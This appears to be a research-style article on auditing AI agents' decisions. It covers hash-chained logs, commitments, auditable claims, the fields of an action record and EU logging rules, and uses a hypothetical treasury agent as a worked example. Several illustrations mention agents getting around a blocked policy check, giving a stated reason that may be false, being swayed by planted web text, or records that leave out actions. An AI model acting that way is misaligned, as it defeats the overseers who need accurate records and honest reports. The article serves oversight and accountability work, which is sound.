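# Auditing the decisions of AI agents: decision trails, checkable explanations and verification of off-chain computation

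## What an audit of an agent's decision has to establish

An audit of an AI agent's decision examines, after the event, what the agent did, whether it followed its owner's rules, and why it acted as it did. An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools that have effects outside the conversation, such as sending messages, changing files or moving money. Those effects remain after the conversation ends, and people who were not watching may later have to account for them.

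The model produces only text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a payment function with an amount and a destination. Separate software, the *harness*, passes the request to the tool and returns the result to the model for its next step. The harness usually writes the log too. The organisation that runs the agent generally also runs the harness, so the main record of the agent's conduct tends to come from a party with an interest in how that conduct looks.

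Auditing becomes pressing when agents can make payments. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes rights and obligations. Once software can give such instructions, the other parties in a market need to know who authorised a payment, under what mandate, and how to reconstruct it afterwards. Agents differ widely in how much freedom they have. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain agents, distinguish agents that answer questions about a balance, agents that carry out an explicit order to swap one currency for another, and agents that pursue a goal, such as a better return, over many steps. In 2025 they described the last kind as still largely experimental.

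### Why the computation happens out of sight

A *blockchain* is a public database that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies and update by agreement. New entries go in as blocks, each containing a cryptographic reference to the one before. A *smart contract* is a program stored in that database, which anyone can call by sending a transaction. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain of this type, and *Technical intro to Ethereum* compares a smart contract to a vending machine that acts when the buyer has met its conditions. Each node runs the program itself and checks that it arrives at the same new state.

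This repetition takes a lot of computation, which Ethereum limits. *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* explains that nodes measure computational effort in units of "gas". Each block has a gas limit, which The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target* put at about 60 million in 2026.

A rough calculation shows how impractical it is to run a language model on-chain. A model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about fourteen billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or piece of a word. An addition costs 3 gas and a multiplication somewhat more. Even at 3 gas per operation, the arithmetic would take 42 billion gas, enough to fill 700 blocks. At one block every twelve seconds, that would use the entire network's capacity for two hours and twenty minutes, not counting the gas needed to read the model's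 parameters from storage.

Planned upgrades do not close this gap. A limit of 200 million gas would cut the figure to 42 minutes. Glamsterdam, the upgrade that clears the way for that limit, still had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). The Ethereum Foundation describes a proposal for the following upgrade under which a node could check a small proof of correct execution instead of replaying the transactions, but somebody would still have to run the computation and produce the proof.

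Large models therefore run *off-chain*, on ordinary servers outside the blockchain, and only the result goes back to it. The blockchain records this result, which may be a number or an instruction. Its nodes agree that the result arrived, but their agreement does not show that it was computed in the stated way. Ordinary data raise the same problem, because a smart contract cannot look up a market price and depends on an outside service, called an oracle, to supply one.

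The same gap exists whenever one party reports a result that another did not see computed, with or without a blockchain. A customer who pays a cloud company for answers from a large model cannot tell from the answers alone whether a cheaper model produced them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem for public authorities. Even if an agency publishes its rule for choosing whom to search at an airport, a traveller who is pulled aside can still wonder whether she was chosen by the rule or by an official on a whim. Reading the program's source code does not help her, because it does not prove that the code produced this particular result. In an audit, "off-chain" therefore covers computation outside a blockchain and any other computation the auditor cannot see.

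### Four cryptographic building blocks

Most of the techniques for closing this gap rest on a few tools.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a standard function computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash. Anyone who kept a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

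A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the message was signed with that key and has not changed since, but not that the message is true.

A *commitment* is a short value, usually a hash, that someone publishes in advance to fix data without revealing them. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document kept in a safe place. The maker can later release the data with an "opening key", and anyone can check that they match the commitment. The key has to add randomness, because otherwise an observer could hash every possible value and see which one matches. A risk score between 0 and 1 with two decimals, for example, has only 101 possible values.

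A *Merkle tree* condenses many items into one hash. It hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries requires only about twenty other hashes along the path to the root.

All four make later changes to a record detectable, but none shows whether the record was true when it was written. Kroll and colleagues add that a dishonest party can commit to gibberish, or refuse to open the commitment when required. Everyone can then see that something is wrong, but not what it is.

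### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three words, which are often used interchangeably. Its example is an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

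The goal is *accountability*, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system kept to the policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system is *auditable* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from the evidence and judging it. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This seems right, since a company cannot reconstruct behaviour that nobody recorded. But an auditable system is not accountable if no one with authority ever reads its logs, even if they are complete.

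Auditability matters most in practice because it is the part that must be in place before anything goes wrong. Suppose the office agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, and the agent then reworded the text and got a human to approve it. If the log records only that the final email was sent, an auditor cannot tell afterward whether the agent worked around the check or never triggered it.

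When Kroll and colleagues discuss the limits of auditing, they use the word in a narrower sense, to mean treating a decision process as a black box and studying how its outputs respond to its inputs. Researchers did this when they sent testers of different race and sex to negotiate for cars. This method can reveal a pattern across many cases, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over a single payment, where an auditor needs evidence from the event itself.

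### Two older lines of work

Cryptographers were working on trustworthy logs long before language models could act. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) considered a machine that must keep a log although an attacker may one day capture it. Their method, which links the entries by a chain of hashes, keeps the attacker from reading the entries made before the capture and from altering or destroying them unnoticed. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains that cryptography cannot prevent the deletion of entries and can only reveal it once the machine next communicates with a trusted one. Entries made after the capture have no protection, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

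That second limit is more serious for agents than for the electronic wallets and network monitors that Schneier and Kelsey had in mind. If the suspect is the agent's own operator, there may be no period before the compromise when the entries could be trusted, because the operator controlled the machine from the first entry.

*Accountable Algorithms* focuses on the decision rather than the log. It argues that authorities should be able to demonstrate *procedural regularity*, meaning that they decide under an announced set of rules and apply those rules consistently in each case. It proposes that the authority publish separate commitments to its decision policy, the inputs in the case and the outcome. Publishing the policy and inputs themselves would let tax cheats study the rules for selecting returns, and the inputs are often private. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that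 a statement is true, then shows that the policy applied to these inputs gives this outcome. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the authority to open the commitments so that their contents can be checked.

Random choices need separate treatment because an official running a lottery, such as the one the US State Department uses to award diversity visas, could draw many times and keep the draw he likes. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program derive all its randomness from a seed, a small recorded number that no interested party controls, so that anyone with the seed can replay the draw. The same concern applies to language models, which usually choose their words partly at random.

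The scheme shows that a rule was followed, but its designers acknowledged that the rule may still be a bad one. Kim's (2017) reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. The objection is sound, and no evidence about one decision, however good, can establish whether the rule itself is a good one.

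### The treasury agent

In a hypothetical case, an organisation lets an agent manage part of its treasury under a rule called Policy T-4. The agent may send up to $50,000 without human approval if a published risk model scores the destination at 0.30 or lower, using data no more than ten minutes old. At 14:02 on 3 June 2026, the agent sends $48,000 to Pool B, a smart contract that holds many depositors' money. It reports a risk score of 0.27 and says it chose Pool B because the alternative, Pool A, was riskier. Pool B fails two days later.

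Rules like this exist in practice. Romandini and colleagues describe ElizaOS, a software framework for agents, which can calculate a risk score for a proposed blockchain operation and automatically block the operation if it falls below a trust threshold set by the user.

The agent complied with T-4 if the policy's conditions held at 14:02, whether or not the transfer later lost money. A pool with a correct score of 0.27 can still fail, and a transfer that breaches the policy can make a profit. The blockchain shows that the amount was $48,000, which is under the limit. The evidence is weaker for the score and the age of the data, which the auditor gets from statements by the side that made the payment.

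Those statements rest on two computations. The first is the risk model, which is small and public, so anyone with the same inputs can in principle run it and check whether the result is 0.27. The three commitments of Kroll and colleagues suit it well, with the model and T-4 as the policy, the market data as the inputs, and the permission to pay as the outcome. The second is the large language model that planned the transfer, picked Pool B and wrote the sentence about Pool A. An organisation can commit to that model's parameters too, but nobody can read a rule from them. T-4 also doesn't require any comparison between pools, so the remark about Pool A could be false without any breach of the policy, and the treasurer who relied on it would still have been misled.

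An auditor of this payment therefore has three questions to answer, and a good answer to one does not carry over to the next.

An audit must first establish whether the record is true and complete. A log can contain an unaltered entry with the score of 0.27 and still omit an earlier attempt in which the same pool scored above 0.30.

If the record is authentic, the auditor then has to establish whether the reported computation took place. An authentic entry that reads 0.27 proves only that the harness received or wrote that number. The number may have come from the published model running on fresh data, from the same model running on hour-old data, or from another program.

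An audit also has to establish whether the stated reason was the real one. Even if the risk model ran exactly as reported and Pool B scored better than Pool A, the language model may have chosen Pool B because of something else in its input, such as a higher advertised return or text planted on the pool's website.

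## Stating a claim that records can settle

Before anyone collects evidence about the Pool B transfer, someone has to state what the evidence should show. Organisations tend to describe their agents with claims like "our agent is safe" or "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check either claim as worded, even with every log.

There is no agreed test for whether an AI agent is "safe". One auditor might count harmful messages and another might check whether the agent has more permissions than its task needs, and they could reach opposite conclusions from the same files. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for checks on statements other than past accounts, states that any conclusion without suitable criteria is open to individual interpretation. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might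 measure by resolved complaints and another by repeat purchases.

The sentence about emails is more definite but still too vague. "Approves" could mean a click in the agent's chat window or a formal permission from another system. One approval might cover a single email or a batch of ten. The sentence also doesn't specify the period it covers or who records the approvals.

### Four elements and three verdicts

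Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule, which determines what verdict follows from the records.

The parties agree on all four before anyone reads a record. Otherwise the operator could read the records and then pick the meaning of "approves" that fits them.

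An audit of a claim that every action met a policy can end in three ways. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues already allowed an undecidable result when they judged single actions, because a log may lack a field the policy depends on. Supporting a claim about many actions also requires evidence that no action in scope is missing from the records.

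Much of this comes from financial auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor considering an engagement must first determine whether the subject matter is appropriate, whether the criteria are suitable and available to the report's readers, and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. If these conditions are not met and the client cannot correct this, the IAASB requires the auditor to decline, unless the law requires otherwise. In Zhao's version, the criteria are the policy, the subject matter is the actions and period, and the evidence is the records.

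The method also uses a distinction from ISA 315, a standard for auditing financial accounts. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that *occurrence* means the recorded events happened, and *completeness* means every event that should have been recorded was. An agent's log can be incomplete even if every event in it happened.

Zhao leaves out three other parts of professional practice: materiality, sampling and auditor independence. This makes the method stricter than an ordinary audit. A financial auditor may test a sample of invoices, ignore trivial errors and offer "reasonable assurance". Under Zhao's method, a single unapproved email contradicts the claim that every email was approved, and a single unexplained email leaves that claim unsupported.

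A claim can fill all four fields and still not be useful. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) found that the automatic format check for a decision-recording template accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all empty, so somebody has to read what the fields contain. The method also fails for some policies because they depend on what a text means. "The agent discloses no identifying information" can have a version number and a time period, but no field in a log shows whether a paragraph identifies someone.

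### The email example

In Zhao's constructed example, a firm's document agent reads the files in one folder, summarises them and emails documents. The operator says that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email that the agent sent with an attachment to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 requires a *grant*, which is a permission issued by an authorization server. This server is a separate system that manages who may do what. The grant must contain the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. This claim is narrower than the operator's sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. An auditor should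 be able to settle it from three records: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the task involves just one outside lawyer. The configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no emails, so the auditor cannot settle the claim about March.

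In State B, email tx-19 has matching entries in all three logs. The authorization server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment hash. The server's entry establishes that this email complied. The auditor can't confirm the claim about March until they have matched every other delivery to a grant.

State C concerns tx-23, an email sent to an outside press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows a user confirmed it in the chat window, but records no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the authorization server's log contains no grant that covers it. If that log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant, the email broke P-7 and contradicts the claim about March.

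The agent's log shows no grant for tx-31 either, but in State D the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so this email is undecidable, and Zhao treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The loss could also affect other emails. P-7 allows approval in advance, so if the missing hour came before tx-23, the lost log could have included a grant for that email, and the contradiction in State C would no longer hold.

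In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the agent's log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 applies only to what the agent sends. Whether the email complies with P-7 remains undecidable until another record, such as an identifier of the sending program at the gateway, shows who sent it.

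Zhao invented these records for teaching and did not run an agent or test the method. Zhao describes a test that would involve planting known violations in complete records, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting the correct verdicts and false contradictions. Until someone runs such a test, nobody will know how often auditors would apply the verdicts correctly to a real firm's logs, which are much messier.

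### Approving the exact action

The confirmation of tx-23 came from the agent's own interface. It shows that software belonging to the side under audit registered a click under a user's account. Kasselman (2026), a draft specification for how agents should obtain permissions, builds on OAuth, a common protocol that lets a program act for a user without receiving the user's password. The draft states that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that developers must bind them to a grant from the authorization server. The server could, for instance, send a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses without going through the agent. The draft is not yet a standard. According to the *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an IETF working group adopted the draft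 and has since replaced it with a successor.

An approval also has to cover the action's *arguments*, the values that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment or a payment's amount and destination. If a user approves "send an email" and the agent fills in the address afterwards, the approval covers almost any email. Kasselman describes transaction tokens, short-lived permissions that become invalid if someone changes a detail such as the amount. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) applies the same idea to evidence. Before a high-risk action, the agent must collect signed statements from independent sources confirming that each condition holds. Each statement applies only to that declared action and expires after a set time.

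Zhao argues that asking a person to approve every action separately may encourage them to approve requests without careful review, and that an auditor can still check a batch approval if it lists what it covers. Neither kind of approval shows what the person understood when giving it.

### Why one side's log cannot support a claim

The verdict in State E is "undecidable" even though the agent's log passed every cryptographic check. Zhao gives a short proof that such a log can never be enough to settle the claim.

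A *world* is one possible history of the month, together with the records it leaves behind. A decision rule uses only the records, so it must return the same verdict in any two worlds whose records are identical. If World 1 and World 2 have identical records, but the claim is true in World 1 and false in World 2, then "supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1. A rule that never returns a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

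Such a pair is easy to construct. In World 1 the agent sends two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs them. In World 2 it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical. Signatures and hash chains don't reveal the omission, because the agent's side signs and chains whatever entries it chooses to write. If a gateway that the agent's side doesn't control records *c*, the records differ and the auditor can tell the two worlds apart.

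The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the audited party records them, its log could show the same approvals even if nobody had approved anything.

It is easier to show that records contradict a claim than that they support it. The claim that every action in scope had a grant is false if the records show one such action and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, whatever other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires independent evidence that would have revealed any violation, and this is sufficient only if no action can bypass the point where that evidence is recorded.

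World 2 is a realistic possibility, since the party that writes the log needs to leave out only one line and has a motive to do so. An auditor can take it seriously without having to rule out every hidden action one can imagine. Professional auditors do not work to that standard, and the IAASB accepts that they can very rarely reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to zero.

The asymmetry also means that operators who expect trouble do better by logging less, unless an undecidable verdict also has bad consequences for them. In State C, the agent's own entry helped to contradict its operator's claim. Without that entry, tx-23 would have been another email of unknown origin, and the verdict would have been "undecidable". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. Where the operator decides what to log, it seems fair that the operator should bear it, and a contract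 could provide for that.

### What the argument assumes

Zhao's proofs depend on simplifying assumptions about the parties. Zhao assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its log but never records actions that did not happen. Zhao also assumes that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, that the audited party cannot alter their records, and that an approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

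State C depends on the assumption that nobody invents entries. People at the firm share the agent's email account, so the gateway's log alone does not show that the agent sent tx-23. The agent's own entry provides that link. If that entry could be false, tx-23 would be as undecidable as the fourth email. Operators have little reason to invent entries that incriminate them, but faulty software can log an email it never sent, and Zhao cites an experiment that added invented entries to agents' logs and removed real ones.

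If independent writers make mistakes, both supported and contradicted verdicts become unreliable. A gateway that misses emails can lead an auditor to support a false claim, while an authorization server that loses a grant can make a proper email look like a violation. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that a compromised source undermines the evidence for every condition it is used to confirm. Brandes writes of records in general that software can check whether they have the right form, but checking whether they are true requires something outside the record.

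The records in the email example are also only weakly independent. The firm's identity team supplies the grant log and its IT department supplies the delivery log. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent, which may satisfy the firm's own managers. But a client whose document went to the press address would see three records from one company. For that client the whole firm is the audited party, so by Zhao's argument the firm's records could not support its claim.

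### The treasury claim

In the hypothetical treasury case, the operator says its agent follows the rules. The auditable version of this claim is "every transfer on 3 June met T-4", which three records should be enough to settle.

| Record | Writer | What an auditor can learn from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | The harness, which the operator runs | The score the agent reported and the transfer it requested | Whether the operator left anything out |
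| Request log | The risk service | Each score the service returned, for which pool and when | Scores from a private copy of the risk model |
| Blockchain | The network's nodes | Every transfer from the treasury's address, with its amount and destination | Which scores came before a transfer |

The claim also needs a decision rule, because T-4 does not specify what happens if the service scores the same pool twice. The parties agree to use the highest score returned in the ten minutes before a transfer, so extra requests can never help the agent. An operator could reasonably read T-4 as meaning the latest score, which rests on the newest data, but then an agent could repeat its request until the score fell to 0.30 or below. The disadvantage of using the highest score is that when a pool's score really improves, the agent may have to wait ten minutes before it can pay. The parties must choose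 the rule before they see the records, because after Pool B's failure each of them would know which rule favoured its side.

The agent's log alone cannot settle the claim, because the harness could have left out a higher score. The blockchain partly fills this gap by recording the amount and any other transfer from the treasury's address that day, so the operator cannot hide a payment by leaving it out of the log. Few agents leave such a complete outside record of their actions. However, the blockchain record covers only the addresses that the claim lists, and it contains no risk scores.

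The case therefore depends on the request log. The transfer took place at 14:02, so the relevant period begins at 13:52. If the service returned a score above 0.30 for Pool B in that period, the transfer broke T-4 under the agreed rule and contradicts the whole claim, even if every other transfer on 3 June was in order. If the highest score was 0.27, this transfer passes the test on risk. The claim is supported only if every other transfer that day also passes and the request log is complete.

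Because T-4 also limits the age of the data, the service's log has to include the time of the data as well as the time of the request. Without that field, the auditor cannot tell whether the transfer met this part of the policy.

If the score is high, the operator might say that a person had approved the transfer, which would make the score irrelevant under T-4. The auditor would then need a record of that approval, dated before 14:02 and covering $48,000 to Pool B. The record would have to come from a writer outside the operator's control, so a confirmation in the agent's own interface would not be enough.

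One loophole remains even with all three records. The risk model is public, so the operator could run its own copy, see a bad score for Pool B, and wait for a better one before asking the service. No request log would show this, and the operator would still comply with the agreed rule, which covers only scores that the service returned.

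## Recording a decision: what to log, in what form and for how long

An auditor of the Pool B transfer can work only with what somebody recorded at the time. Companies that run agents usually keep logs already, mostly so developers can find faults. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, point out that such logging tools assume one party both produces and reads the log, and that this party can change it. For disputes, they propose a fixed entry for every action, with eight fields that trace the action from the model's proposal to its effects.

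### One entry for the transfer

The last column fills in the eight fields for the constructed treasury case.

| Field | What it holds | Constructed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Payment tool: send $48,000 to Pool B |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that applied, their version and the verdict | T-4: "allow", given $48,000, a score of 0.27 and the time of the market data |
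| Human approval | Who approved, what they saw and when | None; the check found that T-4 did not require it |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | Transaction at 14:02 on 3 June 2026: $48,000 to Pool B's blockchain address |
| Effects | What changed, including any error | The blockchain's confirmation, with the transaction's identifier |
| Context provenance | The sources and earlier tool results that the agent used, with hashes | The risk service's reply for Pool B (0.27, with the time of its data); any web pages about the pools |
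| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, its tools and add-ons | Hashes of the harness and of the payment and risk tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

Intent and execution match in this example, but they can differ. If the model outputs "Pool B" and the payment tool looks up the address, a wrong address appears only under execution. A developer who fills both fields from the same variable loses this check. The two "none" entries also matter because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the transfer or that nobody recorded the approval.

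The description of code provenance does not cover the language model itself. An operator who rents a model from a provider has no file to hash and can record only the name and version that the provider reports. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format with an optional field for this information.

Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic agent logs and found that only about one in 77 hits from a plain text search for policy checks was relevant (a precision of 0.013). For delegations, it was about one in 13. Queries on the structured fields returned only relevant entries. This is unsurprising, since the fields exist for such queries, but these queries would save an investigator with thousands of entries a lot of work.

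A log that the harness writes only after an action cannot show that a policy check could have stopped the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif's draft therefore requires two linked records for any action that moves money or changes something outside the agent. The first, written before the action, contains the decision to allow it, and the second contains the result. But the writer supplies the "before" label, so an operator could write both records afterwards. A time stamp from an outside service would rule this out, but the draft makes it optional.

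The draft also recommends that a component other than the agent write the records, arguing that such a component has "no incentive to omit or alter records". This is true if a party independent of the operator runs the component, but a gateway run by the operator is subject to the operator's incentives, so Zhao's argument about one-sided logs fully applies to it.

### Five conditions and one missing field

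A good log entry for one transfer does not make the whole system auditable. According to Nian and colleagues, a complete verdict covers the action, its context, whether the action complied, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. Each part depends on a separate condition, for which they propose two measures.

| Condition | Measures |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
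| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; amount of the run that is missing |
| Policy checkability | Share of policies that the record can decide; time from a violation to its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Protection on a scale from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed; time and computation needed to verify it |

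The phases in the second row include retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents, so a log that omits the office agent's blocked first email scores lower. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to measure, because a log may show no approval phase either when none took place or when nobody logged it. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

A system counts as auditable if it reaches certain thresholds on these measures. Each deployment sets its own thresholds, so two companies can mean quite different things when they call their systems auditable. Calculating the first measure also requires the true number of actions, which cannot be determined from the log alone.

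The most useful result is that a mechanically checkable policy, such as "this tool requires prior approval", becomes undecidable if any field it needs is missing from every log entry that could supply it. This is true however many events the log holds.

To check a transfer against T-4, an auditor needs six facts: the amount, the destination, the time of the transfer, the score, the time of the data behind the score, and whether a person approved. If the harness records everything except the time of the data, the log has five of the six fields and scores 83% on the measure of record quality. But the auditor cannot confirm that any automatic transfer complied with T-4, because the same field is missing from every entry.

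Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from what "needs" means. It also overstates the damage in one respect. When a rule has several conditions, a missing field prevents an auditor from confirming compliance, but not always from finding a violation. If the log shows a score of 0.35 and no human approval, for example, the transfer broke T-4 however fresh the data were. The result is still useful because, before an agent goes live, someone can list the fields that each policy needs and compare the list with the log format. For T-4 this takes minutes, whereas after the transfer it is too late to add a missing field to the log.

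### How far current systems fall short

Nian and colleagues support their case with measurements from three separate systems. In one, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that don't check what the model passes to them.

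These findings are about security and only weakly support conclusions about auditability. A tool that runs a dangerous command can still log that command exactly, which weakens the argument that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and several of the six projects are research code rather than products. The scan makes it plausible that public agent projects are poorly prepared for audits, but it did not measure how well any of them keeps records.

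The evidence on added delay is more direct. Aegis, a software layer between the model and its tools, examines each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay hardly matters, although a call that has to wait for a person will take much longer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack results are weak evidence of how well it would stop attackers who know how the filter works.

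The remaining study examines what an auditor can still find out if the logs are gone. Its method uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's word choice as it writes. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. When the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the comparison methods.

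Figures like these could give an investigator a lead but would not justify blaming anyone. The operator must also have installed the method beforehand, and could have kept a proper log instead. The method would be of little use for the treasury, because a transfer of $48,000 contains no prose. Nian and colleagues accept that recovery cannot check policies or repair a record that someone has altered.

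### What each step relied on

Most agent logs are *traces*, which list steps in order of time. A trace might show that the agent opened Pool B's website, requested a risk score and then paid, but not whether the payment depended on the website. Nian and colleagues note that an auditor has to infer this, because a trace doesn't record what each step relied on. A *dependency graph* records this by linking each step to the earlier results it used.

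Agents often call several tools at once, but the recorder has to write the results one after another. The Flight Recorder therefore tags calls that ran in parallel, so that an auditor does not assume that an earlier entry caused a later one.

The context provenance field supplies the links of such a graph, but some links are stronger than others. When software copies the score of 0.27 from the risk service's reply into the policy check, the harness can record that link with certainty. The link between the website and the choice of Pool B is much weaker, because the harness can record that the page was among the model's inputs but not whether it affected the choice.

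A graph of inputs is therefore better at ruling influences out than at confirming them. If a complete record shows that a page on a third pool's website never entered the model's input, either directly or through another agent or a stored note, then text planted on that page could not have caused the transfer. If the page did enter the input, the text may have caused the transfer, and the auditor needs other methods to find out whether it did.

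Links between records are harder to keep when several organisations are involved. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each request carry a common identifier and references to earlier events. The user's system, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, and an auditor joins the parts. Besides actions and conversations, the design keeps separate records of delegation and changes in permission, so that an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. The service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. For the treasury, this record corresponds to the risk service's request log.

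### Whether to keep the reasoning text

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. The Flight Recorder omits this reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues give three reasons: the text varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers may forbid customers to log it.

The objection about variation is the weakest, because an auditor who wants to know what happened at 14:02 does not need to compare the text with another model's. Privacy is a stronger objection, because an agent that reads customer files may repeat their contents while it reasons. An operator bound by a contractual ban has no choice.

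However, reasoning text is hard to recover if it wasn't logged, because a second run may produce different reasoning and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then. A passage such as "the website offers a higher return" would give the auditor of the Pool B transfer something specific to investigate, even though reasoning text does not always reflect what determined the output.

As a compromise, Sharif allows the entry to include a hash of the reasoning. This prevents an operator from presenting a more convenient version after Pool B has failed, but only if someone has kept the original, because the reasoning can't be recovered from the hash. Where the contract permits it, it is probably sensible to store the encrypted text for a limited time and put its hash in the entry. No verdict on compliance should depend on this text. The agent's statement about Pool A should be logged regardless,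 because it is a message the agent sent.

### What law and standards require

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that score credit applications or screen job applicants. The Act does not mention agents by name. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, the logs have three purposes: to detect risks and substantial changes, to let the provider monitor the system after release, and to let the organisation using it monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

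Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) gives the minimum as six months in both cases, though other rules can set longer periods. Financial firms can keep the logs as part of the records they already maintain for regulators.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing their content. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

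Whether an agent is high-risk depends entirely on what it does, although a Help Net Security article tells developers that theirs is "probably high-risk". Managing an organisation's own treasury is not among the listed uses, so the agent in the constructed case would probably fall outside Article 12. Zhao's email example shows that an ordinary log can be useful if an independent record matches it. The article's author, who develops a tool for signing logs, therefore goes too far in claiming that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed.

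Two technical standards are meant to specify what Article 12 leaves open. One of them, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on AI system logging. According to VDE's summary of the draft, it requires logs to record errors and how the system handled them, including retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person. Nian and colleagues found these phases missing from most agent logs. The German edition's contents list, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), also includes user requests, possible attacks and human oversight among the events that trigger logging. The standard prescribes no fixed format, but an annex provides a sample data model.

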